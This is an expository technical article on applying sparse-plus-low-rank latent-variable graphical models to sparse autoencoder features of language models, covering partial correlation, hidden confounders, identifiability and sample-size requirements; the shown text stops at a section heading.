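# Separating direct dependencies from hidden common causes among neural network features with sparse plus low-rank precision matrices

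## Why correlated features need not be connected

Latent-variable graphical model selection is a statistical method for finding which measured quantities depend on one another directly when something that influences them was not measured. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012) developed it in *Latent Variable Graphical Model Selection via Convex Optimization*, with fields such as psychology, computational biology and economics in mind. The same problem arises in artificial neural networks, where two numbers that a network computes may rise and fall together because they are linked or because both are influenced by something unmeasured. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fit of the full method to an artificial network. The case for trying it rests on the mathematics and on related work, which includes studies of brain-cell recordings and dependency graphs of language-model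 features that don't account for hidden influences.

### Features and maps of features

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron takes a new value at every token. An activation feature is any number computed inside the network for each input, and the simplest example is a neuron's output.

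Neurons are hard to map, though, because a single neuron in a language model tends to encode many concepts at once (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions representing different concepts then overlap, and one neuron takes part in several of them.

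A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each nonzero number. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the list sparse. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 units on the 4,096 activations at layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these SAEs allow only 64 active units per token. The activation of one unit is an SAE feature, and it "fires" when it is above zero. Peng and colleagues' examples include features for Arabic text, for citations in scientific papers, and for the Byzantine Empire,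 the last of which fires on English, French and Spanish sentences.

SAE features are estimates of a trained network's true features, which nobody knows. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

A list of 32,768 features explains little on its own, so researchers want maps of how the features relate. One reason, given by Bhalla and colleagues, is that a single concept can be split among many features. Llama's activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for temperatures along a line. The SAEs in their study split such shapes among many features, each of which fires on one stretch, so a person has to find the whole group of features to see the whole concept.

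The obvious way to find groups of features is to count which ones fire together. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* for an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, another language model. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. When they sorted the features into two clusters, one was for code and mathematics and the other for English prose. With three clusters, the prose group split mainly into short messages and dialogue, and long scientific papers.

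Li and colleagues compare these clusters to the functional lobes of a brain, but the clusters could also mostly reflect the kind of document. Two features can co-occur in a 256-token block without ever firing on the same word, and a feature for semicolons and a feature for loop variables will co-occur in code whether or not the network's computation links them. Co-occurrence counts are not enough to distinguish these two readings. Bhalla and colleagues make the general point that raw co-firing mixes features that jointly represent one thing with concepts that merely tend to appear in the same texts.

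### Correlation, partial correlation and the precision matrix

The covariance of two features is the average, over inputs, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high on the same inputs. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds the covariances of all pairs, with each feature's variance on the diagonal.

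Correlation picks up indirect links as well as direct ones. If feature A moves with B and B moves with C, then A and C will usually be correlated too. Partial correlation is the standard correction. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, define it as the correlation of two variables after removing the linear effects of all the remaining variables. To compute it, one regresses each of the two variables on all the remaining ones and correlates the residuals.

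All the partial correlations come out of a single matrix inversion. The precision matrix is $K = \Sigma^{-1}$, and the partial correlation of features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\rho_{ij} = -\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}.$$

In the best linear prediction of feature $i$ from all the others, the coefficient on feature $j$ is $-K_{ij}/K_{ii}$, where $K$ is the precision matrix. So if $K_{ij} = 0$, feature $j$ adds nothing to a linear prediction of feature $i$ that already uses the remaining features.

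For Gaussian variables, a zero in the precision matrix $K$ has a stronger meaning, which is that the two features are conditionally independent given the others. If the features have mean zero and are jointly Gaussian, their density is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Kx)$, and the exponent is a sum of terms of the form $K_{ij}x_ix_j$. If $K_{12}=0$, no term contains both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so with every other feature held fixed, the density splits into one factor that involves only $x_1$ and another that involves only $x_2$. The two features are therefore independent once the others are known, and learning $x_1$ gives no further information about $x_2$.

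A Gaussian graphical model represents this pattern as a graph. Each feature is a node, and an edge joins two nodes when the matching entry of $K$ is not zero.

When the data are not Gaussian, a zero in the precision matrix still means zero partial correlation, but the two features may depend on each other nonlinearly, given the others. SAE features are far from Gaussian because they are zero on most tokens and never negative, and in some designs exactly $k$ of them may fire at a time. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that Gaussian methods would give inconsistent estimates of conditional independence on such data, so they model on-off firing instead. Anyone who applies a precision-matrix method to SAE features has to answer that objection or limit their claims to linear dependence.

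### Estimating a sparse graph

A precision matrix estimated from a finite sample almost never contains exact zeros, and with fewer samples than features the sample covariance matrix has no inverse at all. The remedy is to assume that most pairs have no edge and to build that assumption into the estimate. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) still describes the graphical lasso as the standard way of doing so. In the form that Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, use, it picks the positive-definite matrix $K$ that maximises

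$$\log\det K \;-\; \operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma K) \;-\; \lambda\lVert K\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance matrix. The first two terms measure how well $K$ fits the data under a Gaussian model. The third is a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and it sets many weakly supported entries to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ generally gives a sparser graph.

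Meinshausen and Bühlmann's nodewise lasso runs a penalised regression of each feature on all the others and draws an edge wherever a coefficient is nonzero. It approximates the graphical lasso's graph with less computation but does not directly estimate the precision matrix.

### Two features that fire in legal text

Both methods can remove only the influence of features that are in the data set.

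Suppose one SAE feature fires on the word "plaintiff" and another fires on citations of statutes, and their only link is that both are more active in legal text. Let $h$ measure how much a passage resembles legal text, with variance 1. As a simplification of how real SAE features behave, let each feature equal $h$ plus its own independent noise, also with variance 1. Each feature then has variance 2, their covariance is 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If only these two features are observed, there are no other variables to adjust for, so their partial correlation is also 0.5 and the graph has an edge between them.

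Now put $h$ on record too. In the order "plaintiff", statutes, $h$, the precision matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\\-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry for the two features is zero. The edge is gone, and each feature has an edge to $h$ instead.

If $h$ is missing from the data set, a larger sample will only confirm the edge between the two features, because they really are dependent given everything else in the data. The mistake is to interpret that edge as a specific link between "plaintiff" and statute citations. Raising the penalty does not solve the problem either. With both features scaled to variance 1, the graphical lasso drops their edge only once $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, and at that setting it also drops the edge of any isolated pair whose genuine dependence produces a correlation of 0.5 or less.

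A large dictionary may contain a feature for legal text in general, but this feature can stand in for $h$ only as far as it measures $h$ accurately. If it also equals $h$ plus noise of variance 1, the partial correlation between the first two features falls from 0.5 to one third. With ten such features, each of the 45 pairs has a partial correlation of 0.1. The graph without $h$ therefore has 45 weak edges among the ten features, although the correct graph given $h$ has none.

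In their appendix, Bhalla and colleagues warn that two features may be correlated because of a third feature "or a latent variable such as topic", and they name the precision matrix as the classical remedy. The precision matrix corrects for the third feature, but it corrects for topic only if topic is one of the recorded variables, and their own graph has no term for unrecorded variables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that when relevant variables are missing, the precision matrix of the recorded ones is generally not sparse, and standard graph selection applied to it is "not useful".

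### What can be hidden in a network that is open to inspection

A hidden variable, or latent variable, is anything left out of the analysis that influences the recorded features. Hidden variables are unavoidable in neuroscience because electrodes miss most of the brain. They also occur in artificial networks, even though a researcher can save every activation of every neuron, because the analysis always leaves out a good deal. A hidden variable causes trouble only if it influences more than one recorded feature, since one that affects a single feature just adds to that feature's variance.

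SAE dictionaries are incomplete. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that standard SAEs with 64 active features per token leave 12–33% of the variance unexplained outside the single direction that dominates the activations. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of all variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Some of the missing variance, but probably not all, comes from features that a bigger dictionary would have learned. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) separates out a part of the error that no linear function of the activations predicts, and its tests suggest that this part contains fewer unlearned features than the rest. An absent feature that varies with several recorded ones acts as a common cause that no column of the data represents.

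Researchers also leave variables out on purpose to keep the computation manageable. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs. Friedman and colleagues reported solving a problem with 1,000 variables, or about 500,000 parameters, in roughly a minute on 2007 hardware. Computers have improved since then, but it is still natural to select some hundreds or thousands of features or neurons and ignore the rest. Each one ignored could be a hidden variable that affects those selected.

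Earlier layers can also make features correlate. Li and colleagues grouped features from layer 12 only, and Bhalla and colleagues used only layer 19. Features at the same layer and token do not feed into one another, because the network computes the activations behind all of them from earlier layers. (An SAE that allows only a fixed number of active features does make whether one is active depend on the others, but that is a property of the SAE.) An edge between two such features therefore cannot mean that one directly affects the other. At best it marks a narrow link, such as an upstream source that these two share with few other features, rather than a broad influence like legal vocabulary that affects hundreds of features at once.

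Finally, properties of the text itself can affect many features at once. Topic and document type are the obvious examples, given the clusters Li and colleagues found. Position in the text is another. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, and they did not want position to affect their results. Word length can also matter. It was the main axis of variation that Li and colleagues found among the word activations they examined at the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers know position and word length exactly and can adjust for them directly, but topic is harder to adjust for because any list of topics is a rough approximation.

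The aim is to remove the few broad influences on the features while keeping the narrow dependencies among them. Removing every influence would leave no variation to study, because a network's activations are a fixed function of its input, and each feature has exactly one value given the complete text.

The method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues tries to find the direct dependencies among features without knowing what the hidden variables are or how many there are. It models the precision matrix of the recorded features as a sparse part minus a low-rank part. The nonzero off-diagonal entries of the sparse part are the edges between features, and the low-rank part represents the effect of a few hidden variables. For neural networks, the question is whether this split can recover the dependencies that remain among features after accounting for influences such as topic, position, upstream activity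 and missing features.

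## What hidden variables do to a precision matrix

Leaving variables out of an analysis changes the precision matrix of the remaining ones by subtracting a matrix whose rank is at most the number of variables left out. This follows from linear algebra and holds whether or not the precision matrix is sparse. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also assume that there are few hidden variables and that few pairs of recorded features still depend on each other given the hidden variables.

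### Removing the hidden variables from the model

Let the vector $x$ hold $p$ recorded features and the vector $h$ hold $r$ hidden variables, all with mean zero and jointly Gaussian. Their joint precision matrix has four blocks:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}S & C\\ C^{\top} & H\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $S$ links the recorded features to one another, $C$ links them to the hidden variables, and $H$ links the hidden variables among themselves. The joint density is proportional to

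$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left(x^{\top}Sx+2x^{\top}Ch+h^{\top}Hh\right)\right).$$

With $h$ held fixed, the only term quadratic in $x$ is $x^{\top}Sx$, so $S$ is the precision matrix of the recorded features given the hidden variables.

Nobody observes $h$, so the data only reflect the density of $x$ alone. To get it, one integrates the joint density over every possible value of $h$, which statisticians call marginalising. Completing the square puts the terms containing $h$ into a convenient form:

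$$2x^{\top}Ch+h^{\top}Hh=(h+H^{-1}C^{\top}x)^{\top}H(h+H^{-1}C^{\top}x)-x^{\top}CH^{-1}C^{\top}x.$$

The first term on the right gives a Gaussian curve in $h$ whose centre depends on $x$. Moving the centre doesn't change the area under the curve, so the integral over $h$ is a constant. The density of $x$ is then proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12x^{\top}(S-CH^{-1}C^{\top})x)$, and the precision matrix of the recorded features is

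$$K=S-L,\qquad L=CH^{-1}C^{\top}.$$

This expression is the Schur complement of the block $H$ in $J$. Sign conventions vary, and *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders* (Yu and Honorio, 2026) uses $S+L$, with the minus sign inside $L$.

The identity doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. It comes from inverting the joint covariance matrix block by block, so it holds for any variables, including SAE features, as long as the inverse exists. Without that assumption, $S$ is still the inverse of the covariance that remains after a linear regression on $h$, but a zero in $S$ means only a zero partial correlation.

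A single nonlinear or categorical hidden cause can add more than one to the rank of $L$. For example, a linear adjustment for an unrecorded topic label with ten categories takes nine indicator variables, so the label can add up to nine.

### What the two parts mean

For Gaussian variables, $K_{ij}=0$ means that features $i$ and $j$ are independent given the other recorded features, while $S_{ij}=0$ means that they are independent given those features and the hidden variables (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning*).

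An edge in $S$ need not be a direct effect of one feature on the other. Yu and Honorio work out $S$ for a linear causal model, in which each recorded feature is a weighted sum of other recorded features, hidden variables and its own noise. If the matrix $B$ holds the weights among recorded features and the diagonal matrix $N$ holds the noise variances, then

$$S=(I-B)^{\top}N^{-1}(I-B).$$

In this model, $S_{ij}$ is generally nonzero if either feature affects the other or if both affect a third recorded feature. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with variance 1, and $x_3$ is their sum plus independent noise of variance 1. Then $S_{12}=1$, and the partial correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is −0.5, because for a given value of $x_3$, $x_2$ tends to be smaller when $x_1$ is larger. Pooling features from several layers should produce edges like this, since two early features can both affect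 a later one. These edges don't arise when all the features come from one layer at one token.

The low-rank part $L$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^{\top}Lv$ is never negative for any vector $v$. This is because $H$ is a diagonal block of a positive-definite matrix, so $H$ and its inverse are positive definite too, and $v^{\top}Lv=(C^{\top}v)^{\top}H^{-1}(C^{\top}v)\ge 0$. The diagonal entries of $L$ therefore cannot be negative, so $K_{ii}\le S_{ii}$. The best linear prediction of feature $i$ from the other recorded features leaves a variance of $1/K_{ii}$, and also using the hidden variables either reduces this to $1/S_{ii}$ or leaves it unchanged.

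Every column of $L$ is a linear combination of the $r$ columns of $C$, so $L$ has rank at most $r$, as Candès and Soltanolkotabi (2012) note in *Discussion*, a published comment on the method.

The rank can also be smaller than the number of hidden variables. For example, if a document's genre and topic are both hidden, and genre affects the features only through topic, then genre adds nothing to the rank because its entries in $C$ are zero.

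A low-rank matrix can have nonzero entries everywhere. For example, one hidden variable linked to 1,000 features produces nonzero entries for all 499,500 pairs of features. In *Rejoinder*, their reply to published comments, Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012) argue that procedures that work on one variable at a time are therefore ill-suited to this problem. The nodewise lasso, one such procedure, can enforce sparsity column by column, but low rank is a property of the whole matrix.

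### A worked example with four features

Take four features with a single true edge, between features 1 and 2, and one hidden variable that affects all four. Let the hidden variable have precision 1 (so $H=1$) and an entry of −0.4 with each feature in the joint precision matrix. Every entry of $L$ is then $(-0.4)^2/1=0.16$, and

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.3&0&0\\-0.3&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
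K=S-L=\begin{pmatrix}0.84&-0.46&-0.16&-0.16\\-0.46&0.84&-0.16&-0.16\\-0.16&-0.16&0.84&-0.16\\-0.16&-0.16&-0.16&0.84\end{pmatrix}.$$

The partial correlation of features 1 and 2 given the other recorded features is $0.46/0.84\approx0.55$. Each of the other five pairs has a partial correlation of $0.16/0.84\approx0.19$. Inverting $K$ gives the raw correlations.

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation given the recorded features | Partial correlation given the hidden variable too |
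|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0 |

All six pairs look connected, although only one has an edge in $S$. Adjusting for the other recorded features weakens the five false links but does not remove them. After this adjustment, the true link looks almost twice as strong as it does when we also adjust for the hidden variable.

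The true pair has the largest value in every column here, so a well-chosen threshold would isolate it. With other numbers, a hidden variable can mask a true dependency as well as imitate one. If $S_{12}$ is +0.16 instead of −0.3, features 1 and 2 have a partial correlation of −0.16 given the hidden variable, but $K_{12}=0.16-0.16=0$. The graph of the recorded features then has five edges, all of them false, and is missing the only true one.

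False edges get weaker as more features share the same hidden influence. In the earlier legal-text example, $p$ features have partial correlations of $1/p$, which is 0.001 for 1,000 features. An ordinary graphical lasso might drop edges this weak and so make the low-rank part unnecessary.

The graphical lasso would not recover $S$, which has no edges, because the raw correlations are still 0.5 and the fitted model must match every sample covariance to within $\lambda$. With features scaled to variance 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, every pair must have a fitted covariance of at least 0.4. The fitted graph must therefore connect all 1,000 features, which takes at least 999 edges.

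The low-rank part $L$ helps more when the overall hidden influence is stronger. In simulations, *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models with Latent Confounders* (Wang, Franks and Oh, 2021) found that including $L$ clearly beat the graphical lasso only when $L$ was large enough relative to the rest of the model.

### Selecting inputs can make $L$ negative

The result that $L$ is positive semidefinite assumes that some variables were left out and that the data were not also conditioned on anything. Peng and Shen (2026) show in *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models* that conditioning on a linear combination of the recorded features adds a positive semidefinite matrix to $K$. With both hidden variables and conditioning, the combined low-rank correction can have negative eigenvalues.

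In the four-feature example, let $s$ be the sum of the features, and suppose a researcher keeps each input with probability $\exp(-s^2/8)$. This favours inputs whose sum is near its mean of zero, and it adds 0.25 to every entry of $K$. The entries of the low-rank correction fall from 0.16 to −0.09, and the five pairs without an edge now have partial correlations of about −0.08. These are negative because, when the sum is kept near zero, a high value of one feature tends to come with lower values of the others. SAEs that allow only a fixed number of active features may create a similar, though not exactly linear, trade-off.

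Peng and Shen's example is brain imaging, where regressing out the average whole-brain signal produces negative correlations that are absent from the raw data. A fit that requires $L$ to be positive semidefinite must either distort $S$ to accommodate such effects or leave them unexplained. Regressing out a known outside variable, such as position in the text, is safer because it only removes that variable's contribution to $L$.

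### The hidden variables themselves remain ambiguous

The data determine only the difference $S-L$, and splitting it into its two parts takes further conditions. But even a researcher who knew $L$ exactly could not tell what the individual hidden variables were. Take any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $M$, and replace $C$ by $CM^{\top}$ and $H$ by $MHM^{\top}$. Then

$$CM^{\top}(MHM^{\top})^{-1}MC^{\top}=CH^{-1}C^{\top}=L.$$

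The new hidden variables are mixtures of the old ones and have exactly the same effect on the recorded features. If the true hidden variables were legal vocabulary and formality, their sum and difference would fit equally well. Lauritzen and Meinshausen (2012), in another comment titled *Discussion*, use this freedom to set $H$ to the identity matrix, which simplifies $L$ to $CC^{\top}$. Rotating the columns of $C$ still leaves $L$ unchanged.

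With one hidden variable, only its sign and scale are ambiguous. In the four-feature example, the best estimate of the hidden variable on a given input is 0.4 times the sum of the features, which accounts for about 78% of the hidden variable's variance. With several hidden variables, a researcher can still estimate where an input lies in the space those variables span, but the choice of axes in that space is arbitrary. These ambiguities don't affect the edges, because changing the sign, scale or axes leaves $S$ the same.

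Choosing particular axes takes extra assumptions. One option is to assume that the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian, as in independent component analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that this works because non-Gaussian data contain information beyond their covariances. But independence seems doubtful for influences such as topic and formality, since legal documents tend to be formal. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, describe another option, which is to assume that each hidden variable has at least two "anchor features" that depend on it alone.

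### How factor analysis and principal components differ

Factor analysis also uses a few hidden variables to explain correlations, but it puts the low-rank term in the covariance matrix. As Moran and Aragam set it out, each feature is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus its own independent noise. If the factors are independent with variance 1, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=WW^{\top}+D,$$

where $W$ holds the weights and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the noise variances. The factors have to explain every correlation. Lauritzen and Meinshausen describe this as the case in which the graph among the recorded features is completely empty.

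Inverting $K=S-L$ shows how the two models are related:

$$\Sigma=S^{-1}+S^{-1}C\,(H-C^{\top}S^{-1}C)^{-1}C^{\top}S^{-1}.$$

The second term has the same rank as $L$, so hidden variables add a low-rank term to the covariance matrix too. *Residual Component Analysis* (2012) models the covariance matrix as a low-rank matrix plus the inverse of a sparse one. If $S$ is diagonal, so is $S^{-1}$, and the model reduces to factor analysis.

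If $S$ has edges, $S^{-1}$ may not be sparse. If we add an edge of −0.3 between features 2 and 3 to the example, features 1 and 3 have a covariance of about 0.11 given the hidden variable, even though there is no edge between them. A low-rank matrix plus a sparse covariance matrix, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention as an alternative, is therefore a different model.

A one-factor model cannot reproduce the original four-feature example, because it requires the product of the correlations for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 to equal the product for pairs 1–3 and 2–4. In the example, these products are about 0.29 and 0.24. Adding a second factor that affects only features 1 and 2 gives an exact fit. *Bayesian Inference for Single-factor Graphical Models* (2025) instead keeps one factor and uses a graph to represent the dependencies that factor leaves unexplained. For a network with hundreds of separate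 pairwise dependencies, a pure factor model would need hundreds of extra factors.

With enough data, we can tell these models apart. In *Improved Estimation and Interpretation of Correlations in Neural Circuits*, Yatsenko, Josić and colleagues (2015) simulated 50 variables under several structures, including a factor model, a sparse precision matrix, and a sparse matrix minus a low-rank one. The estimator whose structure matched the simulated data generally gave the most accurate covariance matrix. The estimators ranked the same on binary data.

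Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the features vary most, but it does not separately model the dependencies that remain. Some researchers subtract the leading components from the covariance matrix and fit a graph to the rest. In the four-feature example, the first component accounts for 5.66 units of variance, but the hidden variable contributes only 4.37, so the subtraction also removes variation that belongs to the features themselves. This leaves features 1 and 2 with a correlation of −0.41, although their correlation given the hidden variable is +0.30.

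Four features are an extreme case. Wang and colleagues show that the subtraction works well when the hidden influence is large compared with everything else, and they recommend it for strong nuisance effects, such as differences between laboratory batches. They also propose subtracting the largest components first, then fitting $S-L$ to what remains.

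## When the two parts can be told apart, and how much data it takes

Adding the same positive semidefinite matrix to both $S$ and $L$ leaves the precision matrix $K=S-L$ unchanged, so infinitely many splits fit any data set equally well. Requiring $S$ to be sparse and $L$ to have low rank narrows the choice, because most such additions fill $S$ with nonzero entries or raise the rank of $L$. Sometimes more than one split still meets both requirements. When only one does, the split is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the recorded features determines it uniquely.

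### Two cases that more data cannot settle

Suppose a hidden variable affects only two features, and those features have no edge between them. With the link strengths from the earlier four-feature example, $L$ has four nonzero entries of 0.16, and $K_{12}=-0.16$. A model with no hidden variable and an edge of −0.16 between the two features gives the same $K$.

The exchange also works in reverse for every edge. If $S_{12}=-a$ with $a>0$, adding $a$ to the entries (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) of both $S$ and $L$ replaces the edge with a hidden variable. (For a positive $S_{12}$, the two off-diagonal additions are negative.) An edge in $S$ can therefore always stand for a hidden cause of just those two features, which limits what we can infer from it about computation in the network. Wainwright (2012), another of the published comments titled *Discussion*, gives the general form, in which the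 matrix $zz^{\top}$ is both sparse and low-rank for any vector $z$ with only a few nonzero entries, and could belong to either part however small it is.

The other failure involves a densely connected group of features. For example, ten features might each have $S_{ii}=1$, with an edge of −0.05 between every pair, for 45 edges in all. This block of $S$ equals 1.05 times the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 0.05, which has rank 1. Ten features with no edges and one shared hidden variable would therefore produce the same $K$.

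Chandrasekaran and colleagues rule out both cases by assuming that the effect of the hidden variables is spread over many features (incoherence) and that no feature has edges to too many others.

### Measuring concentration and density

They make these assumptions precise by considering small changes to each part. Let $\Omega$ be the set of symmetric matrices that are zero wherever $S$ is zero. Adding a member of $\Omega$ to $S$ creates no new edges. Let $T$ be the set of matrices of the form $UY^{\top}+YU^{\top}$, where the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis for the column space of $L$, and $Y$ is any matrix of the same shape as $U$. These are the directions in which $L$ can start to change without changing rank. $\Omega$ and $T$ are called tangent spaces.

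If a nonzero matrix belongs to both $\Omega$ and $T$, a small multiple of it can be added to both $S$ and $L$ without changing $K$, making $S$ less sparse, or, to first order, changing the rank of $L$. The split has no ambiguity of this kind if $\Omega$ and $T$ share only the zero matrix.

Two numbers measure how close the sets come to sharing more. Write $\lVert N\rVert_\infty$ for the largest absolute entry of a matrix $N$, and $\lVert N\rVert_2$ for its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Then

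$$\xi=\max_{N\in T,\;\lVert N\rVert_2\le 1}\lVert N\rVert_\infty,\qquad \mu=\max_{N\in\Omega,\;\lVert N\rVert_\infty\le 1}\lVert N\rVert_2 .$$

The first, $\xi$, measures how concentrated the low-rank part can be. It reaches its maximum of 1 if some combination of the hidden variables acts on only one feature. With $r$ hidden variables spread as evenly as possible over $p$ features, it is on the order of $\sqrt{r/p}$. The second, $\mu$, measures how dense the graph is. It is at most the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of $S$, including the diagonal.

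When $\mu\xi<1$, the two sets share only the zero matrix. Any $N$ in both sets satisfies $\lVert N\rVert_2\le\mu\lVert N\rVert_\infty$ and $\lVert N\rVert_\infty\le\xi\lVert N\rVert_2$, so $\lVert N\rVert_2\le\mu\xi\lVert N\rVert_2$. Since $\mu\xi<1$, $N$ must be zero. Chandrasekaran and colleagues require $\mu\xi<1/2$, which also keeps the two sets a measurable distance apart.

That would be enough if $K$ were known exactly. With a finite sample, two changes to $K$ may be different matrices and still alter the likelihood in nearly the same way. The Fisher information describes this sensitivity. For a Gaussian model it turns a change $N$ in the precision matrix into $\Sigma N\Sigma$, so strong correlations among the features distort the comparison between $\Omega$ and $T$. The stronger condition uses three numbers:

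- $\alpha$ is the smallest response, within each set, to a change from that set.
- $\delta$ is the largest response that spills outside the set.
- $\beta$ is the largest response overall, measured in the other set's norm.

The condition requires $\delta/\alpha\le 1-2\nu$ for some $\nu$ between 0 and 1/2, and also

$$\mu\xi\le\frac16\left(\frac{\nu\alpha}{\beta(2-\nu)}\right)^2 .$$

The bound on $\delta/\alpha$ extends the "irrepresentability" condition researchers already use to prove that the graphical lasso finds the right graph. The bound on $\mu\xi$ is never more than 1/54, much tighter than 1/2, because $\nu$ is at most 1/2 and $\alpha$ cannot exceed $\beta$.

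### The recovery theorem

The estimator adds a second penalty to the graphical lasso. It chooses $S$ and $L$ to maximise

$$\log\det(S-L)-\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\hat\Sigma(S-L)\bigr)-\lambda\bigl(\gamma\lVert S\rVert_1+\operatorname{tr}L\bigr),$$

subject to $S-L$ being positive definite and $L$ positive semidefinite. The trace of $L$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, and penalising it tends to set some of them to zero, which lowers the rank. The number $\gamma$ sets the price of edges relative to hidden variables. The problem is convex, so it has no inferior local optima.

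The penalty also decides the two ambiguous cases. Suppose $m$ features are all connected to one another with equal entries $-a$ in $S$. Edges and a single hidden variable fit equally well, but the hidden variable has the smaller penalty only if $\gamma>1/(m-2)$. With two features, the edge always has the smaller penalty, so the estimate shows an edge. With ten features, the hidden variable has the smaller penalty once $\gamma$ exceeds 1/8.

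Theorem 4.1 of Chandrasekaran and colleagues assumes Gaussian data, $n$ independent samples and the stronger condition above. If the penalties are suitable, then with probability greater than $1-2e^{-p}$ every entry of the estimated $S$ has the correct sign and the estimated $L$ has the correct rank. Zero counts as a sign, so correct signs mean the graph has no false or missing edges.

The theorem requires enough samples, and edges and hidden effects strong enough to detect. Corollary 4.2 weakens some of these requirements by setting $\gamma$ to the largest value allowed. In the table, each requirement is a minimum up to a constant factor. The last row bounds whichever is larger, the spectral norm of the error in $L$ or the largest entry of the error in $S$ divided by $\gamma$.

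| | Theorem 4.1 | Corollary 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of $\gamma$ | anywhere in the permitted range | top of the range, of order $1/\mu$ |
| Samples $n$ | $p/\xi^4$ | $\mu^4p$ |
| Smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $L$ | $\xi^{-3}\sqrt{p/n}$ | $\mu^2\xi^{-1}\sqrt{p/n}$ |
| Smallest nonzero entry of $S$ | $(\xi\mu)^{-1}\sqrt{p/n}$ | $\sqrt{p/n}$ |
| Error of the estimate | $\xi^{-1}\sqrt{p/n}$ | $\mu\sqrt{p/n}$ |

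The number of hidden variables matters only through its effect on $\xi$. If the number of edges per feature stays bounded and the hidden effects are evenly spread, a sample size proportional to the number of features $p$ is enough, even when the number of hidden variables also grows in proportion to $p$.

### A best case with 1,000 features

Suppose a researcher records 1,000 features, 10 hidden variables affect them as evenly as possible, and every row of $S$ has four nonzero entries (the diagonal and three edges). Then $\mu=4$ and $\sqrt{r/p}=0.1$. If $\xi$ is 0.1, the theorem requires on the order of $p/\xi^4$, or 10 million, samples. The corollary requires $\mu^4p$, or 256,000. A language model yields one sample per token, so 256,000 samples are easy to collect, but the theorem assumes independent samples, and neighbouring tokens are not independent.

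These figures are only a guide to scaling. The expression $\sqrt{r/p}$ leaves out a factor of about two, and a direct calculation gives $\xi\approx0.2$. Using this value lowers the theorem's figure to 625,000 but raises $\mu\xi$ from 0.4 to 0.8, above the limit of 1/2. With three hidden variables instead of ten, $\mu\xi$ would be about 0.44.

The required strength of the hidden effects is a bigger obstacle. At 256,000 samples and $\xi=0.2$, the corollary requires every nonzero eigenvalue of $L$ to be at least about 5, even before constant factors are included. But $S-L$ must be positive definite, so no eigenvalue of $L$ can exceed the largest eigenvalue of $S$. That largest eigenvalue is below 2 if the diagonal entries of $S$ are 1 and the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row sum to less than 1. Covering hidden effects with eigenvalues of 0.5 would take 100 times as many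 samples, or 25.6 million.

Theorem 4.1 gives an explicit sample-size constant, which exceeds five trillion even for the most favourable values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\nu$. Most studies also have too few features to meet the limit of 1/54 on $\mu\xi$. With four nonzero entries per row and a single evenly spread hidden variable, meeting it takes at least about 187,000 features. Even a graph with no edges would need more than 11,000. The theorem shows that the approach is sound in principle, but its guarantee does not cover a fit to 1,000 features.

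### What happens with 36 variables

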